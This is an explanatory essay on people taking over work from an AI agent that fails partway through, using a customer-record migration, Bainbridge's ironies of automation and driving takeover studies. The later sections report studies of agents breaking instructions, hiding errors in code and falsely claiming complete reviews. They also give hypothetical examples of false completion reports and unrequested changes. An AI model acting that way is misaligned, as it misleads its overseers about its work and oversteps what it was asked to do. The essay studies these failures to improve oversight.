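# Taking over the detailed work when an AI agent fails partway through a task

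## What it means to take over from an agent that has failed

An AI agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that receives a goal and works towards it by taking its own actions, such as running commands, querying databases, editing files and sending messages. The person who sets the goal is the agent's supervisor. Supervisors often do little while the agent works, but are expected to step in if it stalls or makes a mistake. In a takeover, a person assumes some or all of the detailed work that the agent was doing. Engineers and psychologists began studying similar takeovers long before AI agents existed, in chemical plants, power stations, cockpits and cars, where a machine does the work and a person stands by.

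Suppose a company is replacing the system that holds its customer records, and a supervisor gives an agent a one-sentence instruction to move all 40,000 records to the new system and notify each customer when their record has moved. The agent fails after 26,000 rows have reached the new system, 400 of them duplicates, and 9,000 notices have gone out.

If each duplicate repeats an existing row, 25,600 customers have a record in the new system and 14,400 do not. The supervisor does not yet know which customers are which, whether all 9,000 notices went to people whose records had arrived, whether the duplicates are exact copies or conflicting versions, or whether the agent left something running that is still sending notices. Somebody also has to remove the 400 extra rows, copy the remaining customers and send the remaining notices without writing to anyone twice. The goal has not changed since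 the supervisor typed it, but they now have to deal with the details of carrying it out.

### The four layers of the work

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out the extended control model of human-machine systems in their 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*. An earlier version for driving appears in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau. The model treats an activity as four control loops that run at the same time. In each loop, a person or machine compares the situation with a target, acts, and checks the result. The loops differ in scale. A driver settles the destination in a few minutes, usually before setting off, while each correction that keeps the car in its lane takes less than a second and needs almost no attention.

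| Layer | Driving, after Hollnagel and colleagues | The migration |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Choosing the destination and the criteria for the journey | All 40,000 customers in the new system, each notified after their record moves |
| Monitoring | Following location, traffic, hazards and the car's condition, and making plans from them | Dividing the records into batches, putting copying before notices, comparing counts between the two systems |
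| Regulating | Setting a speed and position for a manoeuvre | Working through one batch: which field goes where, how many rows at a time, what to do with a rejected row |
| Tracking | Holding speed, distance and lane position from moment to moment | Writing one row, reading the database's reply, sending the row again after a timeout |

Hollnagel and colleagues rated the automation of driving as high for tracking, medium for regulating, and low for monitoring and targeting. The migration agent does all three lower layers, including planning, and leaves the supervisor with targeting. This gives the supervisor only limited control, because effective control in the driving model means being in control on every level at once. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (June 2026) takes a similar position for AI. It lists four requirements for control, which are the ability to set and re-set goals, a functioning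 control loop, requisite variety (enough different responses to match the disturbances that may come), and subsystems that pursue goals aligned with the whole. A supervisor who typed one sentence meets the goal-setting requirement but relies on the agent for most of the rest, so the control loop fails when the agent does.

A fault in one layer can also cause a fault in another. For example, a write times out and the agent sends the row again, although the first copy was saved. The duplicate is a tracking fault. It also makes the number of rows differ from the number of customers, so any plan that uses the row count to decide how much copying remains is wrong at the monitoring layer. Inspecting a single row won't reveal the problem.

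There is some evidence that movement between layers separates good recoveries from poor ones. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) analysed airline crews in full-flight simulators. In one scenario, with 12 crews in a Boeing 747, the autopilot stopped following the commanded heading while the crew was climbing away from an abandoned landing. To recover, the pilots had to fly the heading by hand, taking over the two lowest layers while keeping their existing destination and flight plan. The crews handled this well. Three had already switched the autopilot off, and the others found the fault fairly quickly. A bird strike then disabled one engine and damaged two more. The study compared nine crews from the two ends of the range of expert scores. One crew alternated between evaluating and acting, then recapped, and carried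 out five of the seven expected actions. Another, whose pattern was labelled "Discussion and inaction", carried out two. Weaker crews tended to make plans they didn't act on, or to notice things at the controls without including them in the plan.

Nine crews picked for contrast is a small sample, and the score counts every expected action equally, as Woltjer and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the pattern also applies to the migration. A supervisor who deletes duplicate rows by hand but never revisits the plan with the corrected count has taken over the tracking layer, while nobody is doing the work of the other layers.

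Hollnagel and Woods held that it matters to assume several layers, but not exactly how many. Woltjer and colleagues tried three and five before settling on four. *Humanwashing* (2026) separates control loops from information loops and argues that loops of any kind are a poor metaphor for decision systems. The separation is useful here because a supervisor watching a progress log receives information but controls nothing. The criticism of the metaphor is also partly right. Keeping a car in lane means reducing a measurable error, but deciding what a rejected row means for the affected customer does not. The layers are useful for sorting the work, but they shouldn't be treated as equations that govern it.

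### Takeover, stopping, re-instructing and restarting

Taking over is one of several ways the supervisor could respond to the failed migration. The others are easier and leave different problems.

Stopping the agent keeps the damage from growing. The person stopping it doesn't need to understand the task, but does need a working control that also stops anything the agent has started. After the agent is stopped, 14,400 customers are still missing from the new system.

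Re-instructing means typing another instruction, such as "remove the duplicates and continue". The supervisor acts at the targeting layer, or slightly below it, and the agent still does everything underneath. Success depends on the agent being able to find out what went wrong, and there is some reason to doubt that it can if it has just created 400 duplicates without correcting them.

Restarting means running the task again from the beginning, which causes no problems if the first run changed nothing. Here, the first run left 26,000 rows and sent 9,000 notices. The supervisor can delete the rows, but a restart will send the same 9,000 people a second notice.

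In a takeover, the person decides and does things that the agent was deciding and doing. The simplest test is to ask who chooses the next action at each layer of control. If the supervisor redraws the batches and lets the agent run them, the supervisor has taken over monitoring and left regulating and tracking with the agent. If the supervisor writes the database commands personally, the takeover extends almost to the lowest layer. Lundberg's Joint Control Framework, which deals with episodes in which control may shift between people and technical systems, places the change at the "joints" where the two communicate. On that view, a takeover requires something to pass from the agent to the person. A person who starts typing commands while the agent is still running has not taken over, because both are now doing the same job.

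Rules about human oversight tend to cover powers related to taking over, but not taking over itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarizes the EU's AI Act as calling for people who can monitor a high-risk system, intervene, and interpret, reverse, override or disregard its outputs. Someone could have all of these powers over the migration agent and still be unable to finish the migration.

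### Bainbridge's argument

Why would finishing it be hard for a competent person? The classic answer is by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, who wrote about industrial processes that run automatically until something abnormal happens and an operator has to take over. The argument of Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, can be put in five lines:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", plus the duty to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
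2. Taking over needs control skill, to steady the process, and diagnostic skill, to find the fault and decide between shutting down and recovering.
3. People gain and keep both skills by doing the work.
4. Once the process is automatic, the operator no longer does the work.
5. So automation gives the operator a task that is "only possible for someone who is in on-line control", that is, for someone who was already running the process.

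The third line matters most. For control skill, Bainbridge cites studies of process operators moving a plant to a new output level. Experienced operators make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its target, while with inexperienced operators it oscillates around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has monitored for a long time may have become a novice again. For diagnosis, she argues that people develop usable knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results, and that they quickly recall only what they recall often. Diagnosis also requires a current mental picture of the process, which takes time to build. Operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture.

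Operators have to take over a plant when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work, so they ought to be more skilled and less busy than average. Automation tends to leave them with less skill and more to do.

Read literally, the conclusion is too strong. People do take over from automatic systems, as the 747 crews did with their heading. Bainbridge offered the conclusion as a paradox and spent the rest of the paper on ways round it. Some of her remedies weaken line 4, such as letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or having them practise in a simulator. Others reduce what line 2 demands by shutting the process down automatically wherever that is simple and cheap. She adds in closing that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but do worse under it. I think the defensible version of the argument is that a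 person's presence does not ensure that they can take over, and that their ability to do so shrinks as the automation improves unless somebody works to maintain it.

### From process plants to software agents

Bainbridge had valves, reactors and aircraft in mind, and software work differs from them in ways that pull in both directions.

Software work can often wait, which helps the person taking over. Bainbridge separated processes that an operator can shut down from those, such as an aircraft in flight, that someone must keep stable. The migration is close to the first kind. While the copying job is halted, the supervisor can duplicate the database, study the duplicate, try a repair on it and discard it if the repair goes wrong. The halted job doesn't oscillate, so the supervisor hardly needs the fine timing of an expert plant operator, and most of the work is diagnosis. Bainbridge's closing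 remark that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure is encouraging for this kind of takeover.

However, nobody can recall the 9,000 notices. Mitchell and colleagues list agent errors that are much worse than a stray notice, including deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments. Pausing can also cause problems. While the migration is paused, staff who look in the new system will not find 14,400 of their customers.

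A less welcome difference is that an agent may do the same job differently each time. A plant obeys the same physics every day and its controllers follow fixed rules, so an operator can learn how it behaves. Because developers build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions, Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list all the possible action sequences and failures beforehand. A supervisor who studied last month's migration may find that this time the agent used different batches, a different order and a different way of retrying.

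Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". Many people who supervise agents never had the equivalent skills. The person who typed the migration request may never have moved a database, and may have used an agent for that reason. Line 3 of the argument then applies more strongly, because the supervisor has no old skill to refresh. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about people who learn a task with AI and never learn its foundations. They extend it to experts working just outside their field, such as an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

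It is unclear how much of the older evidence applies to office work. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors*. They note that the field has mostly studied tasks of perception and movement, often in emergencies, and ask how far lessons from nuclear accidents and plane crashes apply to work done through information systems. They expect many of these lessons to apply, including a vicious cycle in which people lose the skill to take over and so depend on the automation even more. They also think office work adds another problem, because division of labour keeps people from understanding the whole process even before it is automated. Vu and colleagues draw these propositions from other domains and present them as a research agenda.

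### Whether the ironies still hold

In 2017 Barry Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, returned to Bainbridge's paper in one that borrowed its title, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*. The 2017 paper describes three airliner accidents between 1984 and 2013 in which pilots left the airspeed to the automatic throttle and failed to notice that the speed was wrong. In the 2009 case, on the approach to Amsterdam, the crew had selected 144 knots and the speed fell to 107. Strauch doubted that the ironies would ever go away. He reasoned that no developer can promise a system without anomalies, so the public will want people involved, and those kept mainly as a reserve will have the problems Bainbridge described.

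He also reported that accidents had become rarer. The United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year around 1983, and when he wrote, its latest fatal jet accident was the one in 2013. He credited better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. An industry can therefore become safer despite the irony, if it spends heavily on compensating for it. The supervisor of an office agent typically has no simulator, no licence to renew, and no investigator to report on the 400 duplicates so that others can learn from them.

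Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society applied the argument to AI agents in August 2026. They hold that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces intermediate steps faster than a person can review them, so the person falls back on shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or approving requests out of habit. Approving requests gives no practice in the work, so the person's judgement weakens and the next approval is worse. The three also describe a possible feedback loop that Bainbridge did not have to consider. If developers train agents on users' approvals, training on the approvals of tired users will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even harder.

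Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, so its user has to keep up with a plan already under way. The second is that better tools and fuller logs will fix the problem. They partly agree, but reply that no interface cures fatigue after a long session or gives users expertise they lack. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that current regulations require oversight anyway.

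The objection about tools is stronger for takeover than they allow. They are mainly concerned with people who approve and check steps while an agent runs, and much of their evidence comes from chatbots, decision aids and users' own reports. A halted migration can wait while its supervisor reads, and a good log can then partly replace the memory that operators relied on in the control room. The supervisor still needs expertise to interpret the log, so the objection about expertise holds.

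### The order of a takeover

A takeover has an order, because each step uses what the previous one produced. In the migration it runs like this:

1. Judge the time. How long would it take before a fault did real harm, and could a person get up to speed sooner than that? The supervisor needs an answer before the agent starts, since for a fast, irreversible action the answer may be no.
2. Notice the failure and halt the agent, along with everything it has started. If a queue of notices is still emptying itself, the 9,000 will be out of date before anyone has finished counting.
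3. Establish the state: which 25,600 customers have records, which rows are the duplicates, who received a notice.
4. Choose how far down to step in. Redrawing the plan may be enough, or the supervisor may need to do the remaining copying by hand.
5. Act, and check each result against the goal.
6. Hand the work back to an agent, if any of it is going back, with a description of the task as it now stands. An agent that resumes from the old plan may send the same notices again.

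## Comparing the time a takeover needs with the time available

Before relying on a person as the backup for an automatic system, a designer or supervisor can check whether that person would have enough time. The time budget runs from the request to take over, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, to the point where harm occurs or the automation stops coping. The takeover time starts at the same moment and ends with the person's first deliberate control action. Whatever remains of the budget is the buffer, which the person uses to get the work steady again. The backup only works if

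time budget > takeover time + time needed to steady the work.

Almost all the measurements behind this test come from conditionally automated driving, where the car drives itself within certain limits, the driver may look away from the road, and the car signals the driver to take over when it approaches a limit. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, 2026) reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers and found that researchers measure takeover time to different end points. Some measure until a hand touches the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others measure until the driver makes a meaningful input, usually a steering angle beyond two degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10 per cent. Liang and colleagues chose the later end point because the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations.

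They also separate two uses of the buffer. An experimenter can calculate it afterwards by subtracting the takeover time from the time budget, but a designer has to predict the takeover time and choose the buffer before anything goes wrong. The supervisor of an AI agent is in the designer's position, because they decide whether to rely on a takeover before the agent starts.

### How long drivers take

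Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The slowest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects drivers having no need to hurry. Only five of the 129 studies used real cars. Liang and colleagues compared the pooled figures with 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues reported from four manufacturers' vehicles, and calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds for those takeovers.

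Many of the studies compared two conditions within the same experiment, which is the best evidence on what causes a takeover to be slow or fast. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Condition compared | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert with no other task* | 1.19 s slower |
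| Other traffic instead of none* | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of visual only* | 1.41 s faster |

*Five or fewer studies.

Age had no consistent effect, even though some experiments compared drivers in their twenties with drivers around 70.

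Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, which complicates the comparison. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from earlier research on braking, between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with ten seconds checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the controls. A takeover time measured with a generous budget therefore overstates the minimum. A time measured with a short budget can understate what a safe takeover needs, since several experiments found that drivers with short budgets responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal, and that engineers should concentrate on giving drivers enough time.

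The pooled average is probably shorter than the time drivers need to respond to their first takeover request. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and practice makes people faster. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. However, drivers may hurry less in a simulator because they feel safe, which would make the average longer.

### The slow end of the distribution

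An average of 2.72 seconds says little about the driver who will need the most time. Takeover times are skewed to the right, with most of them short and a long tail of slow ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 averages better than a normal curve. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, and its mean is then larger than its median by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median. Those numbers are enough for a rough calculation:

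- $\sigma^2 = 2\ln 1.123 \approx 0.232$, so $\sigma \approx 0.48$.
- The median is $2.72/1.123 \approx 2.4$ seconds.
- The 95th percentile is $2.42 \times e^{1.645\sigma} \approx 5.3$ seconds.
- The 99th percentile is $2.42 \times e^{2.326\sigma} \approx 7.4$ seconds.

Half of the takeovers in this calculation start within 2.4 seconds, and one in a hundred takes at least three times as long to start. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. By this calculation, about one driver in 70 would use up all seven seconds before doing anything.

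The calculation is only illustrative. It pools averages from very different experiments. The lognormal fit describes those averages rather than individual drivers, and the ratio comes from 14 studies. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend any safe time budget, because crashes come from extreme cases that averages don't capture, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

They found that the mean and the standard deviation rise together, with a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make takeover times vary more. Across all the studies, people holding a device took an average of 3.61 seconds to take over. With that average, the same calculation gives a 95th percentile of 7.1 seconds and a 99th of 9.9. Raising the average by one second adds about two and a half seconds at the slow end, so a seven-second budget is too short for roughly one driver in twenty.

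### Hands on the wheel are not yet recovery

Drivers can put their hands back on the wheel before they understand why they need to. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, tested this with an emergency in a moving simulator. Each of 89 drivers did a visually demanding task while the automated car followed an SUV along a motorway. The SUV then swerved out of the lane, revealing a broken-down vehicle, and a convoy on the left blocked the way around it. Without intervention, the car would have hit the broken-down vehicle in 4.9 to 6.6 seconds.

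Zeeb and colleagues sorted the drivers by how they had divided their gaze between the task and the road. All the groups took about the same time to get ready to steer or brake, but the drivers with the riskiest gaze pattern reacted late and more often did the wrong thing. The researchers explain this with a model in which drivers move their hands and make sense of the scene at the same time. Returning to the controls is almost a reflex, so how soon drivers can act usefully usually depends on how soon they understand the scene.

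*Is Take-over Time All That Matters?* (2016) describes a calmer experiment with 79 drivers and four non-critical situations. Before the request to take over, some drivers wrote an email, read a news text or watched a video, while a control group had no other task. The distractions didn't delay drivers in getting their hands back on the wheel and had little or no effect on when they intervened, but those who had been reading or watching strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane on average. That error is small on a quiet road, but it matters for anyone who plans to use takeover time as a measure of readiness, because takeover times barely changed while the driving got worse.

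In *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) analysed 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments to see how long drivers take to steady themselves after taking control. The drivers had been playing a puzzle game on a phone, and the car normally gave them five seconds' notice. Their eyes settled on the road about two seconds after they took over. Their steering took about eight seconds to settle and their speed eight to ten. Heart rate took more than ten seconds, and skin conductance, a sign of arousal, hadn't settled when the measurements ended. The researchers suspect that a driver in this state can drive reasonably well but might respond badly to a second surprise.

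These times depend on how stability is defined. Gruden and colleagues called a measure stable once its average no longer differed detectably from the later averages, and the last interval they examined began 12 seconds after the takeover. An average can also settle while some drivers are still weaving. The task itself must also have required some of the steering, since the drivers had to change lanes at an intersection and park.

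Other studies that they summarise found longer times. Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" when they felt in full control, and drivers took an average of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds to do so in three experiments. In an experiment by a different Zhang and colleagues, for over five minutes after taking over, about a quarter of the drivers spent more than ten seconds of each minute outside their lane.

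Gruden and colleagues argue that the notice the car gives should be long enough for both reaction and steadying. Using the pooled average of 2.72 seconds for the reaction, the total is about 11 to 13 seconds. That is roughly twice the notice drivers had in the experiments, and it doesn't allow for slow drivers.

### Choosing the buffer

Researchers usually recommend a time budget of 5 to 15 seconds for cars. Liang and colleagues took ten such recommendations and subtracted the takeover times measured in the same studies. The remaining buffers averaged 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They ranged from about 3.9 to nearly 12 seconds, and the longest came from a study that recommended 15 seconds at only 60 kilometres an hour. Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, so drivers typically have more than twice as much time after that action as before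 it.

Six seconds is less than the eight to ten that Gruden and colleagues measured for steering and speed, but the two figures are based on different criteria. A driver can avoid an obstacle while still weaving a little, and many recommended budgets are based on whether drivers avoided a collision or drove acceptably, not on whether they had fully settled. The criteria vary a lot. Yin and Pan found that elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15, while Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and judged ten acceptable because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe.

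The right time budget also depends on the situation. In another study in the review, Tanshi and Söffker report that seven seconds is too long at 80 kilometres an hour but suitable between 100 and 130. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, instead of giving every driver the same number of seconds.

Liang and colleagues also propose that budgets can be too long. They suggest that takeover outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, reach a peak, and then decline slowly. A driver who receives a request long before anything visible has happened may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it, and an unnecessarily long takeover is also inefficient and annoying. This curve is a hypothesis based on their reading of the literature. They haven't measured it, but they describe the experiments needed to do so.

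The evidence that longer time budgets improve takeovers is much better than the evidence that very long ones make them worse. An experiment with 32 drivers suggests that some of the trouble with long budgets may come from how the car uses the time. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compared a single request at motorway exits with a request in three stages (information, warning and command). With the staged request, drivers looked at the road and took over sooner, and were better prepared when they did. The benefit was largest for women and for drivers who waited for the command before acting. An early notice can evidently help if the driver can tell that it isn't yet an order.

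### When a person cannot be quick enough

If the time budget is shorter than any realistic takeover, a better warning won't make the arrangement work. Liang (2026), in the doctoral dissertation *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, applies the idea of a sufficient budget only to situations the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway section or approaching roadworks. For these, Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds on the road. When a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, there is no meaningful budget, and Liang assigns such cases to automated fallback, in which the car itself acts to limit the danger.

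One form of fallback is the minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to the safest condition it can reach, usually by slowing to a stop. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, requires this manoeuvre when the driver doesn't respond to a request. Some researchers would use it sooner. Gruden and colleagues cite two studies, by Butmee and colleagues and by Pipkorn and colleagues, which found that drivers in some situations could hardly steady the vehicle. Both recommended that the car stop by itself in those situations, without asking the driver first.

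Bainbridge had worked out similar rules for industrial plants. Where simple, cheap automatic shutdown isn't possible, what to do depends on how fast the process fails:

- A person can do the shutting down if the process can be left for several minutes while they work out what is happening.
- If a failure develops within seconds and without warning, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they should not build the process.
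- With somewhat slower failures, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic. If there are more actions than a person can perform in the time, the system must do some of them.

The last rule requires operators to practise often in a realistic simulator, and designers to understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the practised responses cover every category. Bainbridge also argues that having run the process by hand would not help the operator in a very fast failure, because nothing in the process's earlier behaviour would have given a warning. In such cases, a more attentive or better-trained person cannot replace an automatic response.

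The rule for fast failures applies to some of what AI agents do. An agent can delete a file or make a payment before a supervisor can read what it is about to do, which leaves no time for a takeover. A person can approve the action beforehand, or software can block it, delay it or make it reversible. If none of these is possible and the loss would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's rule implies that the agent should not be able to take the action.

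### What carries over from cars to agents

The takeover times from driving experiments, measured in seconds, don't carry over to AI agents. A driver sits in front of familiar controls, can usually see the problem through the windscreen, and often drives every day. An agent's supervisor may be in a meeting when it fails, and may then have to find the log, get access to a database and learn how its tables fit together. The driving experiments can't be used to estimate whether this takes ten minutes or a day. A supervisor can only find out by timing a practice takeover on a comparable task.

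Some of the relations between the quantities may carry over, although all the experiments behind them put people at a steering wheel:

- The average understates what a backup needs. Software takeovers could easily have a longer tail than driving ones, because a slow case may involve waiting for a colleague who has the password.
- The first action is a poor sign of recovery. A supervisor who starts deleting rows two minutes after an alert has a short takeover time and may be deleting the wrong rows.
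- Busy people do worse, while people who expect the request, or have done it before, start sooner.
- People use the time they have, so a relaxed takeover on a quiet afternoon doesn't show how fast the same person could be.

The idea that a time budget can be too long is harder to transfer from driving to AI agents. A halted migration isn't heading for an obstacle, so extra time mostly just delays the work. Still, a supervisor could learn to ignore early warnings if they usually turn out to be nothing, much as drivers may ignore a takeover request that seems to have no cause.

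A driver's time budget for taking over a car is largely fixed by the car's surroundings, but a supervisor who can pause an agent's work, as with the migration's copying job, can lengthen it.

### The migration's time budget

In the migration, the agent has sent 9,000 notices when it fails. Suppose notices go out at 50 a minute and the supervisor needs an hour to understand the state of the task. If sending continues during that hour, another 3,000 notices will go out. Some may tell customers that their records have moved when they haven't, and the supervisor can't yet tell which. At the time of the failure, 16,600 customers whose records have arrived have not been sent a notice, so sending could continue for about five and a half hours.

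This takeover needs far more time than the notices allow. Each minute the supervisor spends studying the task, 50 more go out that nobody can recall, and the harm may already have begun. Stopping the sending first is much quicker. If that takes two minutes, 100 more notices go out instead of 3,000, and the supervisor can then spend the hour studying the task without time pressure. The halt gains time in the same way as a practised response, provided that it really does stop the queue, which the next section discusses.

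Even the two-minute figure holds only if somebody is watching. If the agent fails at night and the supervisor returns eight hours later, the entire queue will have gone out. The migration therefore also needs an automatic fallback. A rule could compare the number of rows in the new system with the number of customers copied so far, and stop everything when they differ. It would have triggered soon after the first duplicate, long before there were 400.

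The agent also needs a safe way to stop. A car that cuts its engine in the fast lane has stopped without reaching a condition of minimal risk. For the migration, that condition might mean that no more notices go out, the current batch is either complete or undone, and staff can still read both systems. Killing the program halfway through a batch could leave some customers with incomplete records.

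A deadline can still apply after the agent halts. Suppose the company has promised that every customer will have their notice by nine the next morning, and the agent fails at five in the afternoon, which leaves 16 hours. Sending the remaining 31,000 notices at 50 a minute takes 10 hours and 20 minutes, whether a person or an agent sends them. Adding the hour needed to understand the state brings the total to 11 hours and 20 minutes, if the remaining copying can continue while the notices are being sent. That leaves 4 hours and 40 minutes for removing the duplicates, checking the repair and dealing with anything else.

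A driver needs the available time mainly to react and steady the car. Here most of it goes to work that remains after the supervisor has understood everything, and a faster supervisor can't shorten that work. If the same failure is discovered at 10 p.m., the company will miss its deadline by 20 minutes even if nothing else goes wrong, unless it can send the notices faster or change what it promised.

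## Noticing the failure and stopping the agent safely

A person or a check has to notice that an agent has gone wrong before pausing it can give anyone time to step in. How soon that happens depends a good deal on the kind of failure, because a failure that looks like progress is harder to notice than one that interrupts the work.

### What a failure looks like from outside

| Kind of failure | How it would appear in the migration |
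|---|---|
| Error | The new system rejects the agent's password and the agent stops with a message |
| Stall | The agent waits for a reply that never comes, and the row count stops rising |
| Loop | The agent submits the same rejected batch again and again |
| Drift from the goal | The agent starts correcting customers' addresses, which nobody asked for |
| False report of completion | The agent reports that all 40,000 customers have moved when 14,400 have not |
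| Hidden fault | The agent resends rows after every timeout, so copying continues while duplicates pile up |

A failure that produces an error message is easy to notice. Stalls and loops are also fairly easy to catch if someone measures progress. An activity light stays on while an agent loops, but the number of customers moved stops rising.

Everything on the screen can look normal during drift, a false report or a hidden fault. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to the agent's actions. They kept 16,118 such episodes, each of which could have more than one label. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38 per cent, misread what the developer wanted in 27 per cent, and misreported its own work in 23 per cent. Malformed commands, which are the most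 likely to produce an error message, occurred in 3 per cent. The method misses failures that developers didn't notice or complain about, so the true share of quiet failures is probably higher. The overall rate of these episodes fell between September 2024 and April 2026, but broken instructions and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share.

Agents can also build hidden faults into what they make. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and found that the tools often wrote code that suppressed errors to keep the application running. In one example, a journal application failed to produce a summary and recorded the error in the developer console, but the user still saw "Generating…" and could not tell the failure from a slow reply.

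### Why automation should fail obviously

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that an automatic controller can "camouflage" a failure until the trend is beyond control, because it works against any change in the quantity it controls. If a tank leaks, for example, its controller keeps opening the inlet valve to hold the level steady. The level gauge reads normal until the valve is fully open, and then the level drops. The valve position would have revealed the leak much earlier, so Bainbridge wanted the automatic system to watch for unusual movements as well as wrong values. In the migration, resending rows hides the fault in the same way. The copying rate looks normal, and only a rising count of resent rows would show that the database has stopped replying in time.

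Bainbridge argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously", because gradual failure is hard to notice. This meant not copying graceful degradation, performance that worsens gradually under strain, which engineers often list as an advantage of people over machines. The advice is hard to apply to AI agents, since people value them partly for finding ways round obstacles, and an agent that stopped at every timeout would be useless for moving 40,000 records. A workable compromise is to let the agent retry, but make it stop with a clear message once it passes a set number of retries.

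Bainbridge also argued that it is humanly impossible to watch for unlikely faults, so an audible alarm has to do it. She based this on studies of vigilance, going back to Mackworth in 1950, which found that after about half an hour even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Displaying the correct values beside the actual ones doesn't help much either, because operators won't look at a display that almost never shows a fault. An alarm can also break, and an operator who has seen it work for months is unlikely to notice.

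The half-hour figure may not transfer exactly, because an agent's log, unlike a quiet dial, scrolls constantly, though almost none of it matters. But Bainbridge also gave a reason why monitoring is hard that doesn't depend on boredom. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and a capable agent's wrong decisions often look acceptable.

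### When the agent asks for help

A takeover can start when the agent asks for one, an automatic check raises an alarm, or a person notices a problem. Requests from the agent require the least attention from the supervisor.

Agents often stop on their own to ask the user something. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and found that it stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic also used its Claude model to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn runs from the user's message to the agent's stop. Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21 per cent, to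 clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent. Apart from the diagnostic stops, these are mostly questions about what to do next, and an agent will not stop to ask about a mistake it has not noticed.

Agents often fail to mention gaps in their work, even when their own records show them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve current models five file-review tasks and asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within the amount of text the models could handle at once. The researchers compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened, and counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left out at least one file in 67.9 per cent of 1,140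 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4 per cent of those incomplete runs: 52.8 per cent claimed a complete review, and the rest did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

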